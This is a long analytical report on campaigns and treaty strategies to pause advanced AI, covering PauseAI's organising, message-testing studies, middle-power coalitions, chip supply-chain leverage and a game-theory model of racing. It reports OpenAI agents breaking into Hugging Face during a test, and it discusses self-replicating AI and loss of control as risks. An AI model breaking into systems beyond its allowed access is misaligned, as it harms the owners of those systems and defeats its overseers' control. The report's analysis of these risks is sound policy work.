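Da Rui and Fournes base their account of political pressure on the work of Charles Tilly, a sociologist who held that leaders notice a movement when it shows worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. They use it to answer the objection that clumsy letters persuade nobody, however many are sent. They argue that expert briefers make the argument, while the letters show that voters cared enough to write and will remember the issue at the next election. PauseAI's own emailing tool weakens this signal somewhat, because it lets a supporter send a personalised message in under a minute, which adds to the numbers but shows little commitment.

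Bill Moyer, a movement strategist, argued that lasting movements need people in four roles and tend to stall when one is missing. Citizens show that the concern is normal and legitimate. Reformers work inside institutions, Rebels force the issue onto the agenda through defiance, and Change Agents organise citizens and win over the majority. PauseAI sees itself as a Change Agent and treats ControlAI and MIRI as Reformers. It holds protests to show how many supporters it has and how serious they are, and tries to make those protests look mainstream.

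PauseAI is uneasy about the Rebels. Pull the Plug, a British group that started in January 2026 and has about 300 members, interrupts industry dinners and conferences. In Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, Fournes calls such direct action "extremely counterproductive" and expects the AI companies to use it to turn the public against the whole movement. If Moyer was right, though, a movement without Rebels would be weaker. Da Rui and Fournes describe Moyer's scheme as a practitioner's heuristic, so it cannot settle whether he or Fournes is right.

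The argument about timing comes from Mark and Paul Engler, who wrote a book on nonviolent uprisings. They describe a "moment of the whirlwind", when a single event brings out far more people than a movement's regular members and briefly makes it possible to win what had been politically impossible. Da Rui and Fournes read this to mean that only a movement that already exists can use such a moment. Organisers take months or years to train and the moment may last only days, so the movement needs funding before the crisis.

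### What PauseAI has built

By mid-2026, PauseAI had groups in more than 15 countries, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. It had spent less than $600,000 in total, or about $200,000 a year. ControlAI's proposed budget of $50 million a year is 250 times PauseAI's annual spending. PauseAI's first coordinated campaign involved 12 national groups and produced thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries. Its German group had briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and its French group had its own paid staff and more than 100 paying members.

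Only two people came to PauseAI's first protest in Britain, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). In February 2026, PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people on a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, and called it the largest protest yet to focus specifically on AI. PauseAI UK organised the march with Pull the Plug and other grassroots groups. Pull the Plug campaigns mainly on present harms such as surveillance and misinformation.

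Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that Fournes told the marchers they had "different concerns: safety, ethics, labor, democracy, art, human dignity" but had all concluded that AI should slow down. He and da Rui later wrote that people who came because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at an assembly after the march. One marcher disputes this, saying that the organisers had agreed on the demand beforehand, that nobody at the assembly seemed to change their mind, and that PauseAI's speaker on the march never mentioned extinction.

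PauseAI UK led a larger march to Downing Street on 21 November 2026. News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) put the crowd at "hundreds", while a correspondent of the Russian agency TASS estimated about 1,000, according to Подмосковье сегодня's *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу». У резиденции премьера Британии прошел митинг против ИИ*. The marchers quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* talked about extinction. Pull the Plug planned its own march two weeks later, and its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists data centres, copyright and discrimination among its reasons.

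Of Tilly's four qualities, PauseAI does best on worthiness. Its German group persuaded 152 professors to sign a call for red lines on AI, and more than 60 British politicians signed an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind. Its unity is more doubtful. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints about AI, and critics fear that others could take over a movement like this. PauseAI has also broken publicly with its American namesake, whose leader condemns people for working at AI companies (*PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, LessWrong).

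PauseAI UK has few committed volunteers. In a comment below *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group said it had about 20 people who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes and perhaps 100 who would reliably turn up. Those 100 amount to one for every six or seven parliamentary constituencies. The group hopes to have 10,000 dedicated volunteers one day, or about 15 per constituency.

Movements that people credit with changing policy have been far larger. About a million people gathered in New York in June 1982 to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. An estimated 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, and Congress passed the Clean Air Act that December. PauseAI UK says attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. Starting from 300 in February 2026, that rate predicts

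300 × 2^(9/7) ≈ 730

for November, which is within the range of the two reports. Even from 1,000, reaching a million would take ten more doublings, until the autumn of 2032. PauseAI UK does not expect to get there at a steady pace and is counting on a disaster to bring people out all at once.

PauseAI may not be able to keep its paid staff until a crisis comes. In mid-2026 it was due to run out of money in October. Fournes then announced a donation that would cover about two more months, and said PauseAI would go back to being run by volunteers if it received nothing else. The alarm that autumn brought in volunteers, but it is unclear whether it also brought in money. On 25 November, Gates (2026) still described grassroots groups as "very underfunded" in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*. Vael Gates used to run such a group and is therefore a sympathetic source.

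### Whether organisation has to come first

Research on social movements supports part of the argument. Da Rui and Fournes cite Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having organising experience and ties to other participants. An earlier study, by Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson, found that movements recruit largely through existing relationships. If this is also true of a movement about AI, advertising alone will bring in few people who are willing to give up much, and a network of committed members will take time to grow.

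These studies explain who joins a movement. Showing that prior organisation decides what a crisis leads to would require comparing crises where a movement was already organised with similar crises where none was. Stories of successful uprisings are not enough, because they leave out the prepared movements that failed. Earth Day fits the theory only loosely. A senator proposed it in September 1969, eight months after a large oil spill off California, and its organisers built the campaign in the seven months that followed. They could draw on existing conservation societies and student networks, but there was no standing mass movement when the spill happened.

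PauseAI faced its own test in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His post passed 100 million views. Fortune (2026) noted that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Nobody could have known that this warning would be the one to spread, which is a good argument for having an organisation in place beforehand.

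PauseAI organised protests in London, Paris and Berlin within days, and 681 people signed up as volunteers in a single week, compared with about 100 a week after the Hugging Face break-in. If every view of Coxon's post came from a different person, only about one viewer in 147,000 volunteered. Foot reported that "tens of thousands" had signed up to the campaign, a figure that probably includes lighter forms of support.

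In *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told people working in AI safety to spend the next few days contacting journalists and policymakers. He wanted Donald Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, and Andy Burnham to convene a summit on one. He also admitted that the existing groups had too few people for the work. Nearly ten weeks later, PauseAI UK was marching to Downing Street to ask for regulation again. Its supporters can say that it was too small to count as the prepared movement the theory describes, but unless they name a sufficient size in advance, they could say the same after any failure.

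The most concrete result in the British Parliament that September was Sobel's bill to prohibit superintelligence. Preparation also mattered for the bill, but ControlAI had done that work.

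## The case for starting from everyday harms

ControlAI and PauseAI recruit mainly by warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, take that danger seriously but think the warning puts most people off. They want campaigners to talk first about jobs, children and relationships. In their survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 60 per cent worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs. The researchers expect pressure over these harms to make AI matter more to politicians, who would then have a reason to stand up to the industry. The resulting rules, if well designed, could also reduce the catastrophic dangers.

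The AI Now Institute's *Facing a Changing Industry, AI Activists Rethink Their Strategy* makes a similar case on behalf of activists who worry mainly about the power of technology companies. These activists want people to see AI as something that affects their material lives, not as an "abstract tech thing over there".

### Why a warning of extinction may not move people

Trippenbach and colleagues describe three psychological barriers. People avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, such a reminder makes them cling to their existing beliefs and dismiss the message that reminded them. A slogan about everyone dying may therefore hold their attention only briefly.

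People also underestimate growth that compounds. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three years. Someone who extends the first year's increase in a straight line would expect only 22-fold growth over those three years. This makes forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development feel unrealistic.

The last barrier is that people engage more readily with information they can connect to their own lives, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and most people know the idea from films.

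Nuclear war is a counterexample, since it also threatened everyone, and *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about it, did influence opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

They concede that they inferred the barriers from research on other subjects and have no direct experiment on AI. One of their examples counts against the barrier about death. In August 2025 the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, and a lawsuit over his conversations with a chatbot. Google searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose at the same time. A teenager's death is a reminder of mortality, so the self-reference effect probably explains more of the public's response, since parents could imagine the same thing happening to their own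 child.

### What the message experiments found

Trippenbach and colleagues tested six themes against one another in a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each theme, and asked which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. On average, a person saw each message about three times:

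15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3.

A message's score rises when people pick it as the best of the four and falls when they pick it as the worst. Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, and inequality and mental health scored lower. Existential risk came last overall. It ranked last or second-last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth of the six themes.

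This method, called maximum difference scaling, can only rank messages against each other, so some theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people to write to their representatives. The first-place ranking for jobs also doesn't prove that messages about jobs lead to action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their work but rarely connected the risk with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

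Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, tested 11 arguments about AI in a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026. The arguments included environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects, the lab said it planned to measure both what people said they would do and small real actions such as signing a petition. The lab reports in ZNetwork's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global* that environmental damage was the strongest predictor of willingness to act, while job losses ranked much lower and extinction came last. Anger was more strongly associated with action than fear or anxiety.

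Some supporters of this approach quote the trial's score of 14 out of 100 for the extinction argument, on an index where the environmental damage argument scores 100. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers scaled the index to the best performer. If so, 14 is a position relative to the environmental argument, not the percentage of people willing to act. It would mean that the extinction argument had about a seventh of the effect only if zero on the index stands for no effect.

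The middle of the ranking is also less certain than the ends. If each participant saw one argument and the groups were equal, about 315 people saw each. With groups that size, the share of people who agree to act must differ by roughly seven or eight percentage points between two arguments before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Extinction came last in both experiments, but jobs ranked differently. The experiments took place in different countries, and Trippenbach and colleagues did not include the environment among their themes, so it might have beaten jobs in their test too. The ZNetwork article also includes an appeal to climate donors to fund campaigns against data centres, so its authors have a reason to stress the environmental result.

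People's behaviour outside experiments fits the ranking. Seattle residents sent their city council more than 96,000 emails before it adopted a moratorium on data centres, about half as many messages as ControlAI's supporters had sent to lawmakers in Britain and the United States combined. According to Gizmodo's *75 Data Center Projects Were Disrupted in the First Quarter of 2026*, the disrupted projects were worth $130 billion. But a data centre needs a local permit, so residents can attend a hearing and change the decision. People who fear extinction have no such hearing, which may explain part of the gap.

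### Results that favour talking about catastrophe

Campaigners may not have to choose between raising concern about present harms and raising concern about catastrophe. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* summarises three online experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, involving more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of it but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater worry.

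In a pilot experiment described in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79 per cent of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risk after about three minutes with educational material. This shows at most that the subject can worry people, and some participants may have given the answer they thought the researcher wanted.

A vivid story about a harm may be compelling even if the harm is not real or recent. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which the most compelling story was about an invented future victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, while the other stories came from real news reports. But vivid stories do not always change behaviour. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual report on climate change or an AI-generated letter from the future, in one version from their own future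 child. The letters increased empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports the most important contrary result. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen to a script. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The August script described how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

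The August script still began with jobs, data centres and children, so the result supports starting from everyday harms and then moving on. The comparison is much weaker than a randomised trial, because the two rounds were weeks apart and Engagious also changed other parts of the script. Even so, the rankings from 2025 and March 2026 may understate how well loss of control would do as a subject now. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote eight months before the break-in, and by their reasoning, people should find loss of control easier to imagine once they have heard of an example.

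These tests mostly record what people say or do soon after reading or hearing a message once. Social Change Lab warned in its proposal that messages that work in controlled settings may not mobilise people elsewhere. Signing a petition minutes after reading an argument is also very different from giving up evenings for a campaign, or accepting a treaty that restricts one's own country. To learn about support for a treaty, researchers would have to show people different messages and ask months later whether they would accept such limits.

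### Half-measures and the environmental movement

Trippenbach and colleagues share ControlAI's worry that a general dislike of AI may lead only to half-measures. They warn that pressure over everyday harms could lead no further than symbolic bans or age limits for chatbots, and that companies could dismiss the concern as a moral panic. They therefore want campaigners to press for measures that apply to many kinds of danger, such as safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers.

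Even these measures might come too late for the danger that worries ControlAI. Developers can test a system before release only after they have trained it, whereas the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues limits training itself. A trained system can also do harm before its release, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did during a test.

Both sides cite the environmental movement. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that air quality, biodiversity and energy security were separate issues that eventually formed one lasting policy agenda. Social Change Lab, in an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), credits the climate movement with turning scattered concerns into a global call. ControlAI, by contrast, cites the movement's opposition to nuclear power. Both sides can be right, because a broad coalition can keep attention on an issue for decades and still take positions that work against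 one of its aims.

Opposition to data centres could have a similar effect on an AI treaty. Tech Policy Press' *No Data Centers in Anyone's Backyard* warns that the American government and technology companies, facing resistance at home, are promoting data centres in poorer countries. If large clusters of chips spread to more countries, more governments would have to join a treaty and inspectors would have more places to watch.

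### Whether such a coalition would support a treaty

People have a reason to want a treaty when their own government cannot remove a harm by itself. Some concerns about AI meet that standard much better than others.

| Concern | What a government could do alone | Reason to want rival states bound |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Refuse permits or restrict sites | None for noise or local bills; some for emissions if the project moves abroad |
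| Children and chatbots | Set age limits and design rules for services offered in the country | Little, since the rules can cover foreign services too |
| Jobs | Limit some uses of AI and support people who lose work | Some, if foreign firms automate and undercut domestic ones |
| Superintelligence | Stop its own companies | Strong, because a system built abroad could be just as dangerous |

Campaigns against data centres mostly fit this pattern. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, residents and activists opposed Meta's plan for a 200-megawatt data centre. Meta abandoned the plan in July 2022, and the government later restricted data centres above 70 megawatts to two sites. In Uruguay, Google went ahead with its data centre after making it smaller and agreeing not to use water for cooling. These changes addressed the complaint about drinking water but did not limit what the data centre could be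 used to develop.

Local campaigns can grow into wider ones. The AI Now Institute's *The Need for Transformative, North Star Policy* describes how opposition to individual data centres has led people to organise for broader changes in policy and law. Some of these campaigners also care about what happens abroad, and Tech Policy Press argues that the environmental harm is the same in India as in Virginia. These campaigners might support international rules on water or pollution, but such rules would not stop a company from building superintelligence in a clean data centre.

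Participants in the Engagious focus groups supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe: government safety tests, incident reporting, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on AI chips, state laws if Congress does nothing, and more local control over data centres. The United States could adopt all six without a treaty. However, some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would restrain China, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

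That is direct evidence that a treaty can appeal to people outside the groups that campaign on extinction, though it comes from part of a small sample. But their reason was distrust of China, and in Putnam's two-level game that kind of fear reduces the number of deals both sides would accept. Tighter export controls could also make China less willing to negotiate.

Domestic rules could help indirectly. A country that had set up testing institutes and auditors to protect children and workers would already have part of what it needs to join the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose. Such rules would do much less for the ban that Scher and colleagues drafted, which depends mainly on tracking chips.

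## The case for a treaty led by willing states

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty around the United States and China, which they consider essential to any deal. Other supporters of a treaty doubt that those two will move first. In *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, Capri (2026) sees military AI as a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries would be safer if both held back, but each speeds up because it fears the other won't hold back.

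On this view, concerned countries should agree among themselves first and then bring in the rest. They could make unrestrained AI development disreputable, restrict trade with countries that allow it, or withhold the chips it needs. Starting with willing states also avoids talks in which a few powerful ones can hold up everyone else. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for holding up UN talks on autonomous weapons, which ended in November 2026 without a commitment to binding limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

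Most of these plans depend on middle powers, which are states such as Canada, Germany and South Korea that have economic or diplomatic weight but do not lead in frontier AI. Scholars of international relations have not agreed on a definition of the term, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes.

### How a norm spreads between states

A norm is a shared standard of how states ought to behave. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes a norm's life cycle in three stages. In the first, campaigners, called norm entrepreneurs, persuade governments one at a time, because they can seldom force a powerful state to do anything. Once enough governments have adopted the norm, it reaches a tipping point and cascades, with more states joining largely because others have. Finnemore and Sikkink attribute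 this to pressure to conform, a desire for international legitimacy, and leaders' wish to think well of themselves. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

A norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of states have adopted it, which today would mean about 65 of the UN's 193 members. Women's suffrage is the best-documented example. The first American women's rights convention met in 1848, but only 20 states had given women the vote by 1930. About 48 more did so in the next 20 years. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but many later did so without any domestic pressure.

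If an AI treaty followed the same course, campaigners would have to win over the public only in the countries that moved first. They could not realistically wait 82 years for the tipping point, but some norms have spread much faster, including the one against landmines.

Which states join a treaty matters more than how many. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. A country that had never made or used landmines was not critical to a ban on them, while Britain and France, which made them, were more important. By this test, the United States and China are critical to a ban on superintelligence. The Netherlands and Taiwan may be too, because their companies supply what the leading developers need.

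A UN vote in November 2026 illustrates the difference. A committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union had objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The 79 states in favor make up well over a third of the UN's membership, but the draft mainly affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI, and the United States, which has the most advanced AI industry, opposed it.

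The life cycle describes past successes better than it predicts new ones. Finnemore and Sikkink say that many norms never reach the tipping point, and that nobody had explained why norms tip or could specify in advance where it would happen. A campaign backed by 20 governments might be 25 years from a cascade, or it might have stalled permanently.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The most prominent attempt to start such a process for AI began at the UN in September 2025, when CeSIA, The Future Society (an AI policy non-profit) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international "red lines" that AI must never cross, with robust enforcement.

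More than 200 prominent people signed the appeal at its launch, and by July 2026 it had more than 300 individual signatories and over 90 organisations. They include OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security. Several leading Chinese researchers and the Chinese AI company Z.ai also signed, which is unusual for an appeal of this kind. The organisers count 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and 11 former heads of state and ministers, though former leaders cannot instruct a delegation to negotiate.

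The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* does not use the word "extinction". One of the organisers explained in an online discussion that this was deliberate, because the word would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. The text refers instead to losing "meaningful human control", which would come before most of the worst outcomes and which policymakers find more concrete. ControlAI would see a risk of half-measures in this choice.

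The call also endorses no particular red line, though its organisers offer examples, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on releasing systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction. Another example would prohibit AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". A company could authorise such a system without crossing that line, even if the result was superintelligence. MIRI's draft treaty would prevent this by limiting training whether or not anyone had approved it.

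The organisers' theory of change starts from promises that companies have already made. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers pledged to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable. Nothing stops a company from setting its threshold too high or not setting one, and a careful company may lose ground to careless rivals. Governments would therefore turn the pledges into common rules, in roughly these steps:

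- A "coalition of the willing" promotes red lines in the G7, the G20 and BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China.
- The UN's new scientific panel identifies lines that inspectors could verify.
- States endorse the first red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026.
- A UN meeting in Geneva in July produces a clear list.
- By the end of 2026, either the General Assembly invites negotiations or a group of ministers opens them.

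The call is for an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026, but under this timetable negotiations would only start then.

By late November 2026 there was no sign of either result. On the 24th the UN secretary-general urged countries to set up safeguards within another year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The organisers have had contact with diplomats from more than 20 countries and have held six workshops in five countries. They report that the same six dangers, including loss of control, cyberattacks and harm to children, came up independently at every workshop. That is useful groundwork, but people who attend a workshop on red lines are likely to favour them, and no participant was there to commit a government.

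Nicolas Miailhe, who founded The Future Society, had already written in September that the General Assembly "will not produce a binding agreement" and that its value lay in helping governments agree on what they were talking about (*AI race needs a brake pedal*, The Korea Times). He expects binding rules to follow once the evidence of danger is undeniable. On this view, the willing states' early work prepares for a focusing event, much as PauseAI sees its own organising.

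### A coalition that would put pressure on superpowers

ControlAI and Conjecture, another AI safety organisation, have proposed a treaty that willing states could start without first persuading the superpowers. They argue that a middle power has little to hope for from a race to superintelligence, because it can neither win the race nor make the superpowers stop by itself. It could ally itself with one of them and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty, a strategy the organisations call the "Vassal's Wager". But this strategy fails if the winner breaks its word or if nobody can control the superintelligence.

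Members of the coalition would refuse to develop superintelligence and would accept inspections like those in MIRI's draft. They would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of AI services from them. If an outsider moved on to more dangerous research, members would increase the penalties in steps announced beforehand, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. All members would act at the same time, so that a superpower could not easily single one out for retaliation.

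As a last resort, members could claim a right of self-defence against extremely dangerous AI research, arguing that it was as threatening as an imminent armed attack. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", so this claim would require a very broad reading of existing law.

The treaty would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of both world economic output and world population. Until then, countries could sign without paying the costs or provoking a superpower. Together, the European Union and India have roughly 21 per cent of output and 23 per cent of population, enough to meet both conditions, though neither could meet either condition alone. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea have more than a quarter of output but only about 9 per cent of population, so a group of rich allies of the United States could not bring the treaty into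 force without India or several other large developing countries.

ControlAI and Conjecture expect the coalition to grow because each new member gives the states outside it more to lose by staying out. Rivalry between the United States and China would eventually give each a reason to join before the other. If China joined first, the United States would face an embargo by most of the world economy, including China, and China would face the same if the United States joined first.

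The plan's proponents acknowledge that it depends on timing. A government that expects superintelligence within a few years, and with it permanent dominance, might accept any economic loss to get there. Trade pressure is more likely to work while superintelligence still looks distant, but that is also when middle powers have the least reason to start a trade war over it. If they acted late, their only remaining option would be to threaten force against countries with far larger armed forces.

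### Who controls the supply of chips

Trade pressure would be most effective where a superpower cannot replace what it loses. One or two companies dominate each step of the supply chain for the most advanced chips.

| Step | Main companies | Home government | Limit on its freedom to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States | None, but willing states cannot use this step without American consent |
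| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | It relies on American weapons and support to deter China |
| Lithography, which prints the circuits | ASML, sole maker of the most advanced machines | Netherlands | The machines contain American parts, and the country relies on American military protection |
| High-speed memory | SK Hynix and Samsung | South Korea | It relies on American troops to deter North Korea |

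Taiwan could hurt American developers fastest by withholding finished chips, but it is also the government that most needs American support. The Netherlands has more freedom to act, but a ban on new lithography machines would take longer to work because chip factories would keep using the ones they already own. The ban would work faster if ASML also stopped maintaining those machines.

So far, governments have used this leverage mainly as Washington wanted. In 2020 the United States used its export rules, which cover many foreign goods made with American technology, to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. American export rules cannot compel a sale, so the Netherlands could in principle refuse to supply the United States as well. But Washington could then withhold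 the American parts that ASML needs to build machines for any customer.

An embargo on both superpowers would also hurt the United States more than China, which already does without ASML's best machines and is trying to build its own. American officials would have some reason to see the embargo as favoring China, which would make them less willing to negotiate.

Nor would an embargo remove the chips that developers already have. The United States holds about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). If training methods kept getting three times more efficient each year, a fixed stock of working chips could in two years do what would now take

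3 × 3 = 9

times as many. An embargo would slow American developers down considerably, but stopping them would still require an agreement about the chips on their own territory.

### Whether the leaders could ignore it

The main objection to all these plans is that the countries leading in AI can ignore a ban they have not joined. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht sees no way an American government would let other countries decide its AI policy. He says most powerful decision-makers on AI have not heard of the red lines campaign. He also points to the EU's AI Act, which the EU has repeatedly delayed enforcing. He expects that if a rule became a real burden, American companies would get their government to help them avoid it.

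This objection is strong against a treaty that relies on stigma alone, because a country that stayed out would lose some respect but keep the technology. ControlAI and Conjecture answer that their coalition would penalize countries that stay out. Leicht credits them with spelling out what it would take to constrain a superpower from outside. He agrees that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but thinks that using it would be "economically suicidal". In his view, the plan gives members no way to back out gradually and rewards those who defect.

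Other advisers are telling middle powers to use their leverage differently. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that they secure access to frontier AI, and later ensure that any superintelligence will refuse to overpower them. The *Blueprint* urges them to build frontier models together, which would give a treaty another party to restrain. A Dutch or Korean government could therefore expect a tempting American offer soon after it threatened an embargo.

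In the online discussion of the middle-powers proposal, a critic made a similar point about American pressure on individual members. A co-author replied that very heavy penalties for leaving might help, but that the leaders of middle powers would ultimately have to believe deeply in the danger. The plan thus depends on persuading governments, as ControlAI is trying to do through its briefings, and on those governments staying persuaded during a trade war.

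Leicht also doubts that public attention helps. He thinks foreign rules influence American companies most when officials negotiate them before politicians and voters take notice. Now that AI is a prominent issue, governments guard their control over it, and American opponents can dismiss safety rules as European imports. If he is right, a campaign that makes AI a priority for voters would encourage willing governments to act but also give the US government more reason to resist.

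He allows for one situation in which middle powers might use their leverage anyway. If advanced AI drained their economies and shifted power to the countries that develop it, they might feel they had no choice but to try to halt its development. They would be acting out of fear of poverty and domination, so such a coalition might settle for a share of the profits and some security guarantees, even if development continued.

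## The case for persuading governments and companies from within

Leicht thinks officials negotiate best before voters take notice. A more hopeful version of this view holds that a treaty on a dangerous technology comes about when the officials, scientists and industry leaders closest to the technology conclude that restraint serves them. Public opinion plays at most a minor role in this account.

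American and Chinese leaders reached an understanding in this way in November 2024, when they agreed, with little public attention, that decisions about nuclear weapons should not be left to AI. In The Korea Times, Miailhe treats this as a precedent for talks on loss of control over AI. He wants independent evaluation of AI systems first, and eventually an international body to enforce binding rules.

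Officials can also act quickly against companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But one government imposed these controls alone and relaxed some of them within weeks. A treaty needs a rival's consent, and critics of a pause argue that each country would gain by racing ahead whatever the other did.

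### When a pause would serve a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests that argument with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 appeal for a prohibition.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states each choose once whether to pause or race. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so if it still reaches superintelligence first, nothing goes wrong. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. They chose that figure after reviewing surveys of AI researchers.

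The payoffs are as follows:

- A state that wins safely gets 1.
- A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W. W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1.
- If the winner loses control, both states get −C, where C is the cost of losing control.

Suppose that the two states are equally capable and that the winner takes everything (W = 1). If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so each can expect a payoff of 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance of winning rises to about 68 per cent. (This assumes a moderate amount of uncertainty about the technology, 0.2 on the model's scale.) The racer can then expect

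0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C).

The table gives one state's expected payoff at three values of C.

| C | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 | −0.03 |

When C is 0.5, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with 0.35 each instead of 0.50. When C is 1.5, each state does best by copying the other, so a mutual pause is stable only if each trusts the other to keep to it. When C is 3, each state does better by pausing, even if its rival races.

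In general, pausing is the better reply to a rival that pauses when

C ≥ W × q × (1 − e^(−B)) ÷ r − 1.

Here q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, r is the risk of losing control, and B is the speed gained by racing, which the model sets at r divided by the uncertainty. In the example, B is 0.15 ÷ 0.2 = 0.75, and the condition becomes

C ≥ 1 × 0.5 × 0.528 ÷ 0.15 − 1 ≈ 0.76.

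Above about 2.16, by a similar formula, each state should pause whatever the other does.

A gap between the two states makes agreement harder. If the leader has a 73 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice, the trailing state will join a pause only if C is at least 1.57. It would probably lose if both paused, so it gives up little by racing. The leader has more to lose and would pause at a much lower value of C, so at C = 1 the leader pauses while the trailing state races.

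China is behind in this race, so on this model an agreement depends mainly on how Chinese leaders see the danger. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* draws the same conclusion and adds that cutting China's supply of chips would not change its reasoning. The formula suggests that cutting the supply could even harden Chinese resistance, because a wider gap raises the level of harm the weaker state would have to expect before it paused.

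### Perceived danger and perceived advantage

Roussel and colleagues point out that leaders act on the harm they perceive, which expert warnings and public concern could change. The researchers argue that perceived harm has risen since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 AI summit, and the new safety institutes. They also cite Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Most of this evidence is Western, and none of it measures how a head of government weighs catastrophe against victory.

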